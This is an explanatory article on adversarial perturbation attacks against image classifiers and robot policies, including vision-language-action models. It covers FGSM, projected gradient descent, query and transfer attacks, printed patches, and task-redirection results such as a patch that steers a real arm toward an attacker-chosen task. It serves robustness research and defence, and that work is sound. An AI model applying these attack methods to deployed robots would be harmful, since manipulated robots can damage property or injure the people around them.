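# Bounded-perturbation attacks on robot policies: the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and gradient-free variants

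## Robot policies, small perturbations and attacker access

A bounded-perturbation attack on a robot policy is a small, deliberately computed change to the robot's sensor input that makes the robot fail at its task. A policy is the trained function that maps observations, such as camera images and joint readings, to movements. Around 2013 researchers found such perturbations for image classifiers, the neural networks that name the object in a picture. The same computations work on robot policies, which contain the same kind of network. Unlike a classifier's wrong label, a robot's error moves something and so changes the situation in which the policy makes its next decision.

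### From camera to motor and back

In the robot-arm experiments in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025), the policy receives readings of the arm's position and two colour images of 84 by 84 pixels, one from a camera facing the arm and one from a camera on its wrist. An encoder compresses the pixels into a shorter list of features, and an action head turns the features into a movement, which the policy outputs as seven numbers.

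Large policies that also take a written instruction work the same way, with one extra stage. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) attacks a vision-language-action model (VLA) in which a language model outputs one of 256 levels for each part of the movement, and a decoder converts these levels into numbers. Three of the seven numbers shift the hand along the x, y and z axes, three rotate it, and the last opens or closes the gripper.

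A controller must still convert these numbers into motor commands. In robosuite, a simulator for robot arms, the policy supplies a desired configuration 20 or 30 times per simulated second, and a separate controller computes the joint torques needed to reach it. ManiSkill's *Controllers / Action Spaces* describes a similar arrangement in another simulator, where one controller converts a relative hand movement into target joint positions and then drives the motors towards them.

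The perturbation δ enters only between the camera and the encoder, so the policy receives o + δ instead of the observation o. The encoder, action head, controller and motors all still work as designed, but the robot is acting on an altered image.

After the arm moves, the camera takes a new picture and the cycle repeats. Many policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of movements, and the controller executes all or part of it before the next picture. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, call this a closed loop because each action changes both the surroundings and the observations available for later decisions. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, give a simple example of what a false observation can do in a closed loop. An attacker makes the altitude reading too high while a policy is landing a spacecraft. The policy fires the thrusters late, so the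 craft is lower and faster than it should be, and a correct reading one second later may come too late to prevent a crash.

### The threat model

A measurement of robustness means little without a statement of what the attacker may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this statement a threat model and divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without a threat model, a claim that a system is robust is either impossible or trivially easy to disprove by experiment.

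An attacker usually wants only to make the robot fail at its task, such as putting a cup on a shelf, but a targeted attacker wants a specific outcome. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the robot completed a different task chosen by the attacker while still receiving the user's original instruction.

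*Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) states the standard restriction on the attacker, who may alter the observation within a fixed bound but never the true state of the world. The attacker can change the image of a cup, for example, but can't move the cup. The taxonomy in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) also covers attacks that alter the action after the policy has chosen it, and attacks on the physics, such as a shift in the robot's mass distribution that makes it lose its balance.

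### How large a small change is

The bound needs a way of measuring δ, which is a list of d numbers, one for each input value. Three measures, called norms, are common:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary geometric length, √(Σ δᵢ²).
- The L1 norm is the sum of all the changes with their signs dropped, Σ |δᵢ|.

Attacks that follow Goodfellow and Madry mostly use the L∞ norm. The attacker must keep the perturbation δ within a budget ε, so that ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. This means no input value can change by more than ε, but any number of values can change.

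A colour camera image of 84 by 84 pixels has 84 × 84 × 3 = 21,168 values. Suppose each value lies between 0 and 1 and the attacker changes all of them by 0.0625, the budget that Kalra and colleagues used. The perturbation then has an L-infinity norm of 0.0625, an L2 norm of 0.0625 × √21,168, or about 9.1, and an L1 norm of 0.0625 × 21,168 = 1,323. An all-black and an all-white image of this size are about 145.5 apart in L2. The 9.1 is an upper limit, because attacks clip the result to the valid range and a pixel that is already white cannot get brighter.

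Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, used this correspondence to compare attacks fairly, setting budgets of ε for L-infinity, ε√d for L2 and εd for L1. Budgets matched in this way still allow very different changes to an image. With an L1 budget of 1,323, an attacker could turn 441 pixels from black to white, enough for a solid block of 21 by 21. The matching L2 budget of 9.1 allows about 27 such pixels. The L-infinity budget allows no change that large to any pixel, but it does allow a faint change across the whole image.

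Published budgets use different pixel scales, so the printed numbers cannot be compared directly. A budget is proportional to the width of the scale, and the same perturbation has twice the budget when pixel values run from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) reports ε = 0.06, which is about half the 0.0625 of Kalra and colleagues once both are on the same scale.

| Budget as published | On a 0 to 1 scale | On a −1 to 1 scale | In steps of an 8-bit image (0 to 255) |
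|---|---|---|---|
| 16/256, Kalra and colleagues | 0.0625 | 0.125 | about 16 |
| 8/255, Ye and colleagues | about 0.031 | about 0.063 | 8 |
| 0.06 on a −1 to 1 scale, Li and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.06 | about 7.7 |

Kalra and colleagues found their perturbation barely perceptible to a person at the smallest values of ε they tried, and increasingly visible as they raised ε towards 0.125.

### Loss and gradient

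The attacker still has to decide which values to raise and which to lower within the budget, which requires two ideas from neural network training.

A loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is. In behaviour cloning, a policy learns to reproduce recorded human demonstrations. A common loss for such a policy is the squared difference between the action it predicts and the action the demonstrator took, which is zero when the two match exactly.

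A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, that gives how fast the loss rises as that number increases. If the slope is 3 for one pixel value and −2 for another, raising the first by 0.01 adds about 0.03 to the loss, and lowering the second by 0.01 adds about 0.02. Each effect is tiny, but they add up across an image's 21,168 pixel values. These increases are approximate because the slopes themselves change as the image changes.

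Training follows the gradient with respect to the network's internal weights, downhill, until the loss is small. An attack leaves the weights alone and follows the gradient with respect to the input, uphill. In symbols, the attacker looks for

max L(π(o + δ), a) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where π is the policy, L the loss and a the action it ought to take. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step towards this maximum, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller ones. The attacker does not even need to know the right action. Li and colleagues simply took the policy's own output on the clean image as a and pushed the attacked output away from it.

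### What the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access has the network's weights, which are needed to compute a gradient exactly. An attacker with black-box access has neither the weights nor knowledge of the design, and grey-box access is anything in between. The US standards institute NIST (2025) counts several situations as grey-box, including knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters. Kalra and colleagues use the term for an attacker who knows the learning algorithm and the architecture, trains a policy of the same type, and attacks the target with a perturbation computed on that policy. Huang and colleagues, however, call nearly the same situation black-box.

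The label "black-box" covers two kinds of attacker. One can query the target, feeding it images and reading off its actions. By comparing outputs for slightly different inputs, this attacker can estimate the gradient without seeing any weights, a technique called zeroth-order estimation. The other cannot query the target and has only a similar model, so it computes the perturbation on that model and hopes it also works on the target, which is called a transfer attack. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), a paper about language models, calls the case with no direct access "no-box", but papers on robots rarely make this distinction. Readers therefore have to check which kind of attacker a "black-box" result refers to.

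Li and colleagues measured how much each level of access helps an attacker against one policy, a world-action model, which predicts future images along with its actions. They tested it on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, and kept the budget the same throughout.

| Attack on the joint world-action model | Task success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98.1% |
| Random noise | 71.0% |
| Transfer from a related model | 64.1% |
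| Queries to the target | 61.5% |
| White-box gradients | 49.2% |

Attacks are stronger when the attacker has more access. The transfer attack does nearly as well as the query attack, though its source model was closely related to the target. Li and colleagues describe random noise as much weaker than their attack, yet noise alone (second row) lowered this policy's score by 27 points, compared with 37 for the query attack. Most of the query attack's effect therefore reflects the policy's poor tolerance of any disturbance, and only the remaining 10 points come from the search. Readers can't separate these two effects in a published attack result that lacks a random-noise baseline.

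Queries also take time. The attack made 17 calls to the model before each action chunk. In a test of different query budgets, the search took between 2.6 and 28.7 seconds per chunk, using prototype code that also collected statistics. Such delays are workable in simulation but too long for attacking a moving arm.

Researchers usually assume white-box access when measuring a policy's robustness, even when no real attacker would have it. Carlini and colleagues point out that a policy that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less, but the reverse does not hold.

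### Digital perturbations and printed patches

An L-infinity perturbation changes each pixel by its own small amount, so the attacker has to alter the image after the camera captures it and before it reaches the network. Xiao and colleagues mention doing this through malicious software in the image-processing code or interference with a wireless link between the robot and computer. They list ten attacks on observations in their taxonomy and classify all of them as not physically realisable. Li and colleagues likewise do not claim that their perturbations would work as patterns in the physical world.

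An attacker who controls the image stream could black it out or replay old footage, and has no reason to keep changes to each pixel value within 8 steps out of 255. The threat model therefore predicts real attacks poorly. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded attacks highly limited and a poor match for real threats.

The better argument for bounded attacks is that they test the worst case. Random trials are bad at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the failure. A directed search can find it directly. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) similarly argues that a self-driving car's worst-case behaviour is worth knowing even if nobody intends to cause a crash. A policy that fails under a tiny bounded change will almost certainly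 fail under more realistic attacks too, but one that passes may still fail under a different kind of change. It may even fail within the same bound, because testers usually can't compute the true worst case and a better search may find a failure that the last one missed.

A printed patch is one of those other shapes: the attacker puts a coloured sticker or sheet of paper where the camera will see it. *CertVLA* (2026) models an attacker who can replace the pixels inside a single connected region with any values. Ye and colleagues write the whole-image and patch attacks in the same notation. The whole-image attack feeds the policy o + δ, where o is the camera image and every entry of δ is at most 8/255 in magnitude. The patch attack replaces o with δ under a fixed mask and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Their patches for LIBERO covered about 3.5 percent of the image. A pixel inside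 the patch may go from black to white, so the perturbation's L-infinity norm can be as large as the pixel scale allows. The patch is conspicuous, but it needs no access to the robot's computer.

A patch must still work when a camera captures it, and viewing angle, lighting and print colours all change how it looks. Wang and colleagues found that their patches caused failure rates of up to 100 percent in simulation but a little over 43 percent on a real arm. The two threat models have no common scale of severity, and a policy's score under one does not predict its score under the other.

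### Action error and task success

Most attacks maximise the error in a single action because they can compute the gradient of that error. People near the robot care about whether it completes the task. The standard measure of this is the task success rate, the share of rollouts (complete runs from start to finish) that succeed. A larger error in a single action does not always lower this rate.

Wang and colleagues measured both how far attacks changed the robot's actions and how often the robot failed. They divided the deviation an attack caused by the largest deviation possible. Without any attack, the robot failed in 23.5 percent of rollouts. Of two attacks on the same three position numbers, one caused an average deviation of 11.4 percent and a failure rate of 99.5 percent, while the other caused a larger deviation, 14.5 percent, but a lower failure rate, 89.7 percent. This is partly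 because some movements hardly matter for some tasks. When they forced the hand's rotation about the x axis to zero, the average failure rate was 67.6 percent, compared with 98.2 percent when they did the same for the y axis.

The loop is another reason, because small errors can accumulate in it. In one attacked rollout that Li and colleagues describe, the arm began plausibly, drifted, knocked over nearby objects and then failed to grasp the second object it needed. Drift also takes the robot into situations that no recording contains. Ye and colleagues show a scene in which three perturbations tuned on recorded images matched the attacker's desired actions more closely than their own perturbation did, but all three failed when the robot ran. Ye and colleagues' perturbation succeeded because they had recomputed the desired actions at the states the attacked robot reached. Across five VLAs,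 their complete method raised the rate of successful redirection from 46.9 to 85.2 percent on the layouts used to build the attack.

Success rates are also subject to sampling error. Kalra and colleagues ran 150 rollouts for each of their main results, which gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points when the true rate is one half. Experiments on real robots usually have far fewer trials. Ye and colleagues' printed patch redirected a real arm in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for the older method, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

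## One gradient step: Goodfellow et al. on image classifiers

Adversarial examples are slightly altered images that fool a classifier. The first researchers to find them ran a slow numerical search for each image. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced the search with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which became standard. They derived it from the claim, still disputed, that neural networks fail under small perturbations because they behave too much like linear functions.

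### The best perturbation of a linear function

A linear function multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. A perturbation δ therefore changes its output by

w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_dδ_d.

An attacker who wants to raise the output can choose each δᵢ separately, because an L-infinity budget limits each input value on its own. Input i can contribute at most ε|wᵢ|. The attacker gets that much by raising the input by ε if its weight is positive and lowering it by ε if its weight is negative. The best perturbation is therefore

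δ = ε · sign(w),

where sign(w) replaces each weight with +1, −1 or 0. The output rises by ε Σ|wᵢ|, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. With weights of 3, −2 and 0.5 and a budget of 0.01, the perturbation is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01) and the output rises by 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.005 = 0.055.

The third input has one-sixth the weight of the first but moves just as far, because budget left unused on one input can't go to another. Under an L2 budget, the inputs share a single limit, and the best perturbation is proportional to the weights.

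### From a linear function to a network

A network is not linear, but over a short enough distance its loss nearly is:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + ∇ₓL(x, y)·δ.

Here x is the image, y its correct label and ∇ₓL the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The gradient now plays the part of the weights, so the same reasoning gives FGSM:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The attacker runs the network forwards once to compute the loss and backwards once to compute the gradient, then adds δ to the image and clips any pixel outside the valid range. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, calculate that the loss should rise by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. For logistic regression, which puts a linear function through a fixed S-shaped curve, FGSM is exact, meaning that no other perturbation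 within the budget raises the loss more.

For targeted attacks, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give a one-step version:

δ = −ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y_target)).

The minus sign makes the step lower the loss for the attacker's chosen label. In the main experiments, that label was the one the network rated least likely.

### Why tiny changes add up

The 84 by 84 colour image from the previous section has 21,168 input values. Suppose a linear function of those values has weights that are all 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative, and ε is 0.01 on a 0 to 1 scale, or about two and a half steps out of 255. Each input can shift the output by at most 0.0001. FGSM makes every shift change the output in the same direction, so they add up to 21,168 × 0.0001, or about 2.12.

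If the attacker instead picks each sign at random, the shifts mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of √21,168 × 0.0001, or about 0.0145. Both perturbations change every pixel by the same amount, but the aligned one has about 145 times the effect, which is the square root of the number of inputs. The ratio is lower when the weights differ in size, about 116 if they follow a bell curve.

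Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a matching result for the L2 norm. If the boundary between two labels is flat or only slightly curved, random noise has to be about √d times larger than the worst-case perturbation to change the label. They also considered an attacker who can search only a random subspace with a hundredth of the image's dimensions. The theory predicts that this attacker needs a perturbation ten times the worst-case size. On four image classifiers, the size needed was on average 4 to 10 percent above that prediction.

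By this reasoning, random noise of the maximum size allowed to an attacker should have almost no effect. Li and colleagues' random-noise test showed that robot policies can be more fragile than that.

Goodfellow and colleagues also concluded that the effect of an aligned perturbation grows with image size. If there are n inputs and the average absolute weight is m, the perturbation changes the output by εmn, which grows in proportion to n while the change to each pixel stays the same. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the output on the clean image also grows with n, so the ratio between the two is unchanged. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and at 200 by 200. Both classifiers got 2.7 percent of clean digits wrong, and both required a typical change of about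 0.16 per pixel to be fooled on 99 percent of digits.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the argument in another way, by accounting for the size of a network's initial weights. Designers typically set these to about 1/√d for a unit with d inputs, so the aligned change grows with √d and not with d. For the example image, that gives 0.01 × 145, or about 1.45, against a clean output of around 1. Simon-Gabriel's group tested this by enlarging small photographs from 32 to 256 pixels a side, copying neighbouring pixels, and training a network at each size. Accuracy on clean images stayed the same, but the sum of the absolute gradients grew linearly with √d, and vulnerability rose with it.

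The two experiments probably disagree because the clean pixels' contributions add up differently. Tanay and Griffin's weights looked like an average 3 minus an average 7, so the clean pixels' contributions reinforce each other, just as the attacker's do. In a network with random initial weights, the clean contributions largely cancel, so the attacker's effect grows relative to theirs as the image gets larger. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that ordinary training did not remove this advantage, though strong adversarial training did. Higher resolution therefore makes a network easier to attack only in some conditions.

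### The 2014 experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM mainly on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits of 784 grey pixels each, and on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. They mainly used a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

| Classifier | Dataset | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
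|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (one linear layer) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A maxout network of this kind misclassified about 1 percent of clean digits. Under attack, it misclassified most digits and assigned nearly full confidence to its wrong answers. The radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular stored points, misclassified more than half the digits but assigned almost no confidence to those answers. Averaging twelve maxout networks did not help, since an attack on the whole group still produced an error rate of 91.1 percent.

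The MNIST budget of 0.25 on a 0 to 1 scale is large. It is four times the budget that Kalra and colleagues used on robot arms, and the change is plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that each pixel is essentially ink or no ink, so people can still read the digit. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to rescaled pixels with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it isn't comparable with either figure.

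Goodfellow et al. showed a single example from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Changing each pixel value by 0.007, equal to the smallest step in an 8-bit image, altered the label that the network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. Kurakin and colleagues later reported ImageNet error rates of 63 to 69 percent for budgets from 2 to 32 steps out of 255.

### Training on the attack

FGSM is cheap enough to run at every step of training, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it to harden the maxout network. They trained on an equal mix of two losses, one on the clean image and one on its FGSM version, and recomputed the perturbation as the weights changed:

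½ L(x, y) + ½ L(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), y).

Adversarial training cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. It also slightly improved accuracy on clean images. A larger network trained this way averaged 0.78 percent error over five runs, against 1.14 percent for the same design without adversarial training. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an adversarial example, its average confidence was still 81.4 percent.

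Two control runs showed that the direction of the perturbation mattered. Networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size still had error rates of 86.2 and 90.4 percent under FGSM.

Later work showed how little the 17.9 percent result guarantees. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on one-step targeted attacks. With perturbations limited to 16 out of 255, the network was 73.9 percent accurate against that attack. When they split the attack into many small steps within the same limit, accuracy fell to 1.5 percent, barely above the 0.7 percent of a network without adversarial training.

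They also found that a network trained on FGSM examples can learn to infer the correct label from the perturbation, because the perturbation depends on that label. Their ImageNet network became more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. The effect was small in the 2014 MNIST network, at 79 of 10,000 test images with an ε of 0.3. They therefore advise testers to compute the attack from the network's predicted label instead of the true one.

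One-step training can also lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under attack suddenly drops to near zero after a certain point in training (*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, 2025). *SORA* (2026) connects this collapse to overshooting. The loss surface curves so sharply along the gradient direction that a full step passes the peak and lands where the loss is lower, so the network trains on examples that are not hard. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to the narrow range of directions that a single step can produce.

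### Does linearity cause the failures?

Goodfellow and colleagues had several reasons for blaming linearity. Designers favour nearly linear units because they are easy to train. Attacks calculated by assuming linearity reliably fool networks. The scores a maxout network gave each digit changed almost linearly with ε. Different networks also tended to make the same mistakes, as one would expect if each had learned roughly the same linear function. When a linear softmax classifier and a deep maxout network both misclassified an attacked digit, they agreed on the wrong label 84.6 percent of the time.

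However, a linear classifier with many inputs doesn't always have adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin built two classes of 100 by 100 pixel images. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier with 10,000 inputs, one per pixel, learned to ignore the left half. The only way to change its answer was to turn the right half grey and then the other colour, which a person would also see.

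Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured linearity directly. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible images into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. Their algorithm finds every point where a straight line between two images crosses into a new region. They drew one line from a test image to its FGSM version and another to a version with an equally large random perturbation, then compared the number of regions per unit of length.

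The lines crossed many regions, and usually more in the FGSM direction than in the random one. If the strict linear explanation were right, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. For one group of normally trained networks, the median ratio of FGSM to random density was 1.36, with the middle half of cases between 0.99 and 1.76. Sotoudeh and Thakur's poster gives the example of a bird picture that was classified as a "cat" after FGSM, where the density was about 213 in the FGSM direction and 129 in the random one.

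Sotoudeh and Thakur also checked how much the slopes changed between regions, since crossing many regions would matter little if the slopes barely changed. The gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250 percent on average. They also found that adversarially trained networks had up to five times fewer regions along the same lines. The more robust networks were therefore more linear, which fits poorly with the theory that too much linearity makes networks vulnerable.

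These results refute the claim that the network is linear between an image and its FGSM version, but they don't rule out the weaker claim that the slope of the loss along the line between them stays positive. The change in loss depends only on that slope, which can stay positive even when thousands of individual pixel slopes shift a great deal. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) proves that one step along the gradient flips the output of a random network with high probability, and the proof needs near-linearity only in that direction. It covers an L2 version of the step and untrained weights, so it shows what is possible but doesn't settle what happens in trained networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that average gradient size predicted vulnerability almost perfectly in trained networks, but they limited perturbations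 in that test to 0.5 percent of the pixel range, where a linear approximation is most likely to hold.

A newer explanation for why networks are sensitive in particular directions is that their features overlap. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, so a change aimed at one feature disturbs others. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) calculated the best attack on small linear networks from these overlaps, and gradient attacks found nearly the same direction. When they gave the network enough dimensions to keep every class separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. They conclude that linearity lets gradient attacks work while overlap determines which directions are weak, and that overlap is one sufficient cause among several. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial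 Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that overlap may be the main cause, but acknowledge that the field has no consensus.

To test a network with FGSM, a tester computes the perturbation, feeds the altered image to the network and checks whether the answer changes. A wrong answer counts whatever the reason for it. Curvature matters when the attack fails, because a single long step may have overshot a smaller perturbation that would have worked. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests on an ordinary ImageNet network, the one-step targeted attack reduced accuracy to 27.2 percent at a budget of 8 out of 255 but only to 29.5 percent at 16, so doubling the budget made the attack slightly weaker.

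## Many projected steps: Madry et al. on image classifiers

To avoid overshooting, an attack can take shorter steps and compute a new gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues had already attacked classifiers this way when Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the idea for both testing and training in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), became the usual test of robustness, though many networks that passed it later turned out to be fragile.

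### The min-max problem

Ordinary training chooses the weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues instead minimise the average loss after an attacker has changed each image as harmfully as the budget allows:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

E stands for the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is training. The attacker knows the weights and chooses the perturbation after they are set, so the formula assumes white-box access. It also defines robustness without specifying a particular attack. If the maximum loss for an image is small enough, no perturbation within the budget can make the network misclassify it.

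Since testers usually can't compute the inner maximum exactly, accuracy under an attack is only an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy.

Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarial training roughly solves the same problem, using FGSM as the attack and putting half the weight on clean images. Mądry and colleagues trained only on attacked images and used a stronger attack.

### The algorithm

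PGD under an L-infinity budget works as follows:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each input value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, and move every value by a step size α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
3. Clip every value so that it lies within ε of the original and inside the valid pixel range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. If time allows, restart from new random points and keep the most harmful result.

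In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ),

where Π is the projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed range with the nearest point inside it. Here that just means clipping each value separately. With ε = 0.1, a pixel that starts at 0.95 can end anywhere between 0.85 and 1. The word "descent" is in the name because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.

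The step size and number of steps have to suit the budget. On handwritten digits, Madry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3. These steps can move a pixel by up to 0.4 in total, which is enough to get from its original value to the edge of the allowed range but not to cross the range's full width of 0.6.

### An example where FGSM fails

Suppose an attacker wants to maximise

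f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.1x₂ − 5x₁x₂,

starting from (0, 0) with a budget of 0.1. The gradient is (1 − 5x₂, 0.1 − 5x₁), which equals (1, 0.1) at the start. Both signs are positive, so FGSM moves to (0.1, 0.1). A linear function with these slopes would rise by 0.11, but the product term takes away 0.05 and leaves only 0.06. The attacker would have done better to leave x₂ alone and get 0.10.

PGD with steps of 0.05, started from the origin for simplicity, finds the mistake after one step:

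| Step | Gradient before the step | New point | Value of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.1) | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.0425 |
| 2 | (0.75, −0.15) | (0.10, 0) | 0.10 |
| 3 | (1, −0.4) | (0.10, −0.05) | 0.12 |
| 4 | (1.25, −0.4) | (0.10, −0.10) | 0.14 |

Once x₁ has grown, the slope in x₂ becomes negative, so PGD starts lowering x₂. In the last two steps, clipping holds x₁ at 0.10. The final value of 0.14 is the highest possible within the budget.

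PGD can still get stuck at a local maximum. For x₁ + x₂ + 20x₁x₂ with the same budget, a run from the origin climbs to (0.1, 0.1), where the value is 0.4. If both inputs start below −0.05, both slopes are negative, and PGD climbs to the opposite corner, (−0.1, −0.1), where the value is 0. Every small allowed move from there lowers the value, so PGD stays there unless it is restarted from a different point.

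### Danskin's theorem and the training step

Training has to lower the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause, and that maximum changes with the weights. Mądry and colleagues attack each image, hold the perturbation fixed and take an ordinary training step on the attacked image, without accounting for that change.

They justified the shortcut with a classical result, Danskin's theorem. Under this theorem, if the loss changes smoothly with the weights for every fixed perturbation, and one allowed perturbation is worse than all the others, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that perturbation. The trainer can therefore treat that perturbation as fixed when computing the gradient. If several perturbations tie for worst, the worst-case loss has a kink, and its slope in any direction is the largest of the tied perturbations' slopes in that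 direction.

Real networks don't meet these conditions. ReLU units make the loss non-differentiable at some points, and PGD finds a local maximum that may not be the worst case. Madry and colleagues argued that training almost never lands exactly on one of those points, and that a training step computed at a local maximum still lowers the loss for the perturbation PGD found. The second argument applies only to perturbations that PGD can find.

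They also made a mistake about ties. They stated that a step down the gradient at any of the tied perturbations lowers the worst-case loss. Their proof shows only that a step up the gradient raises it. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample, and a small one is easy to construct. Take a network with two weights and two possible perturbations, A and B:

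- the loss under A is 1 + 2θ₁ + θ₂
- the loss under B is 1 − θ₁ + θ₂

At θ = (0, 0) both losses are 1. A training step of size 0.1 against A moves the weights to (−0.2, −0.1), which lowers A's loss to 0.5 but raises B's to 1.1. A step of the same size against B lowers B's loss to 0.8 but raises A's to 1.1. Either step therefore raises the worst-case loss from 1 to 1.1, although lowering θ₂ alone would reduce both.

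*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that Latorre and colleagues' remedy is to combine the gradients from several adversarial examples. In the small example, one third of A's gradient plus two thirds of B's gives (0, 1), the direction needed. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that the combined direction improved robustness faster early in training. PGD training still did better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a common design. They say that current theory can't explain why, so the case for PGD training rests on experiments.

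### The 2017 experiments

On MNIST, an ordinary network classified 99.2 percent of clean digits correctly and 6.4 percent under FGSM with a budget of 0.3. After PGD training, the same design scored 98.8 percent on clean digits and 95.6 percent under FGSM. It scored 93.2 percent under PGD with 40 steps and 89.3 percent under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

Mądry and colleagues examined the network to see how it did this. After training, only 3 of the 32 filters in the first layer were still in use, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter compares each pixel with a threshold and outputs zero for anything darker. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so a threshold removes much of the perturbation. When they built these features in by hand and skipped adversarial training, PGD fooled the networks on every test image.

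Thresholds help much less with photographs. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 8 out of 255, trained with 7 attack steps of size 2, and compared a standard residual network with one ten times as wide.

| Network | Trained on | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard | FGSM images | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
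| Standard | PGD images | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The networks trained on FGSM images are highly accurate under FGSM but fail completely under PGD. They even classify FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, because of the same label leak that Kurakin and colleagues found. A tester who used only FGSM would have ranked these networks far above the PGD-trained ones.

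PGD training with seven attack steps takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training, because it adds seven forward and backward passes to each training step. It also lowered the wide network's accuracy on clean images by 8 points.

Madry and colleagues argued that robust networks need more capacity because the boundary between two labels has to avoid a whole box around each image, not just a single point. Very small networks could learn to classify MNIST digits from clean images, but when trained against PGD they predicted the same class for every image. On CIFAR-10, widening the PGD-trained network raised its clean accuracy by 7.9 points but its accuracy under 20-step PGD by only 2.1.

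The wide PGD-trained network was harder to attack without access to its weights. Seven-step perturbations computed on an independently trained copy left it 64.2 percent accurate, compared with 50.0 percent for perturbations computed on the network itself. Perturbations from an undefended network of the same design left it 86.0 percent accurate, barely below its clean accuracy. A transfer attack from an undefended model is therefore a very weak test of a defended model's robustness.

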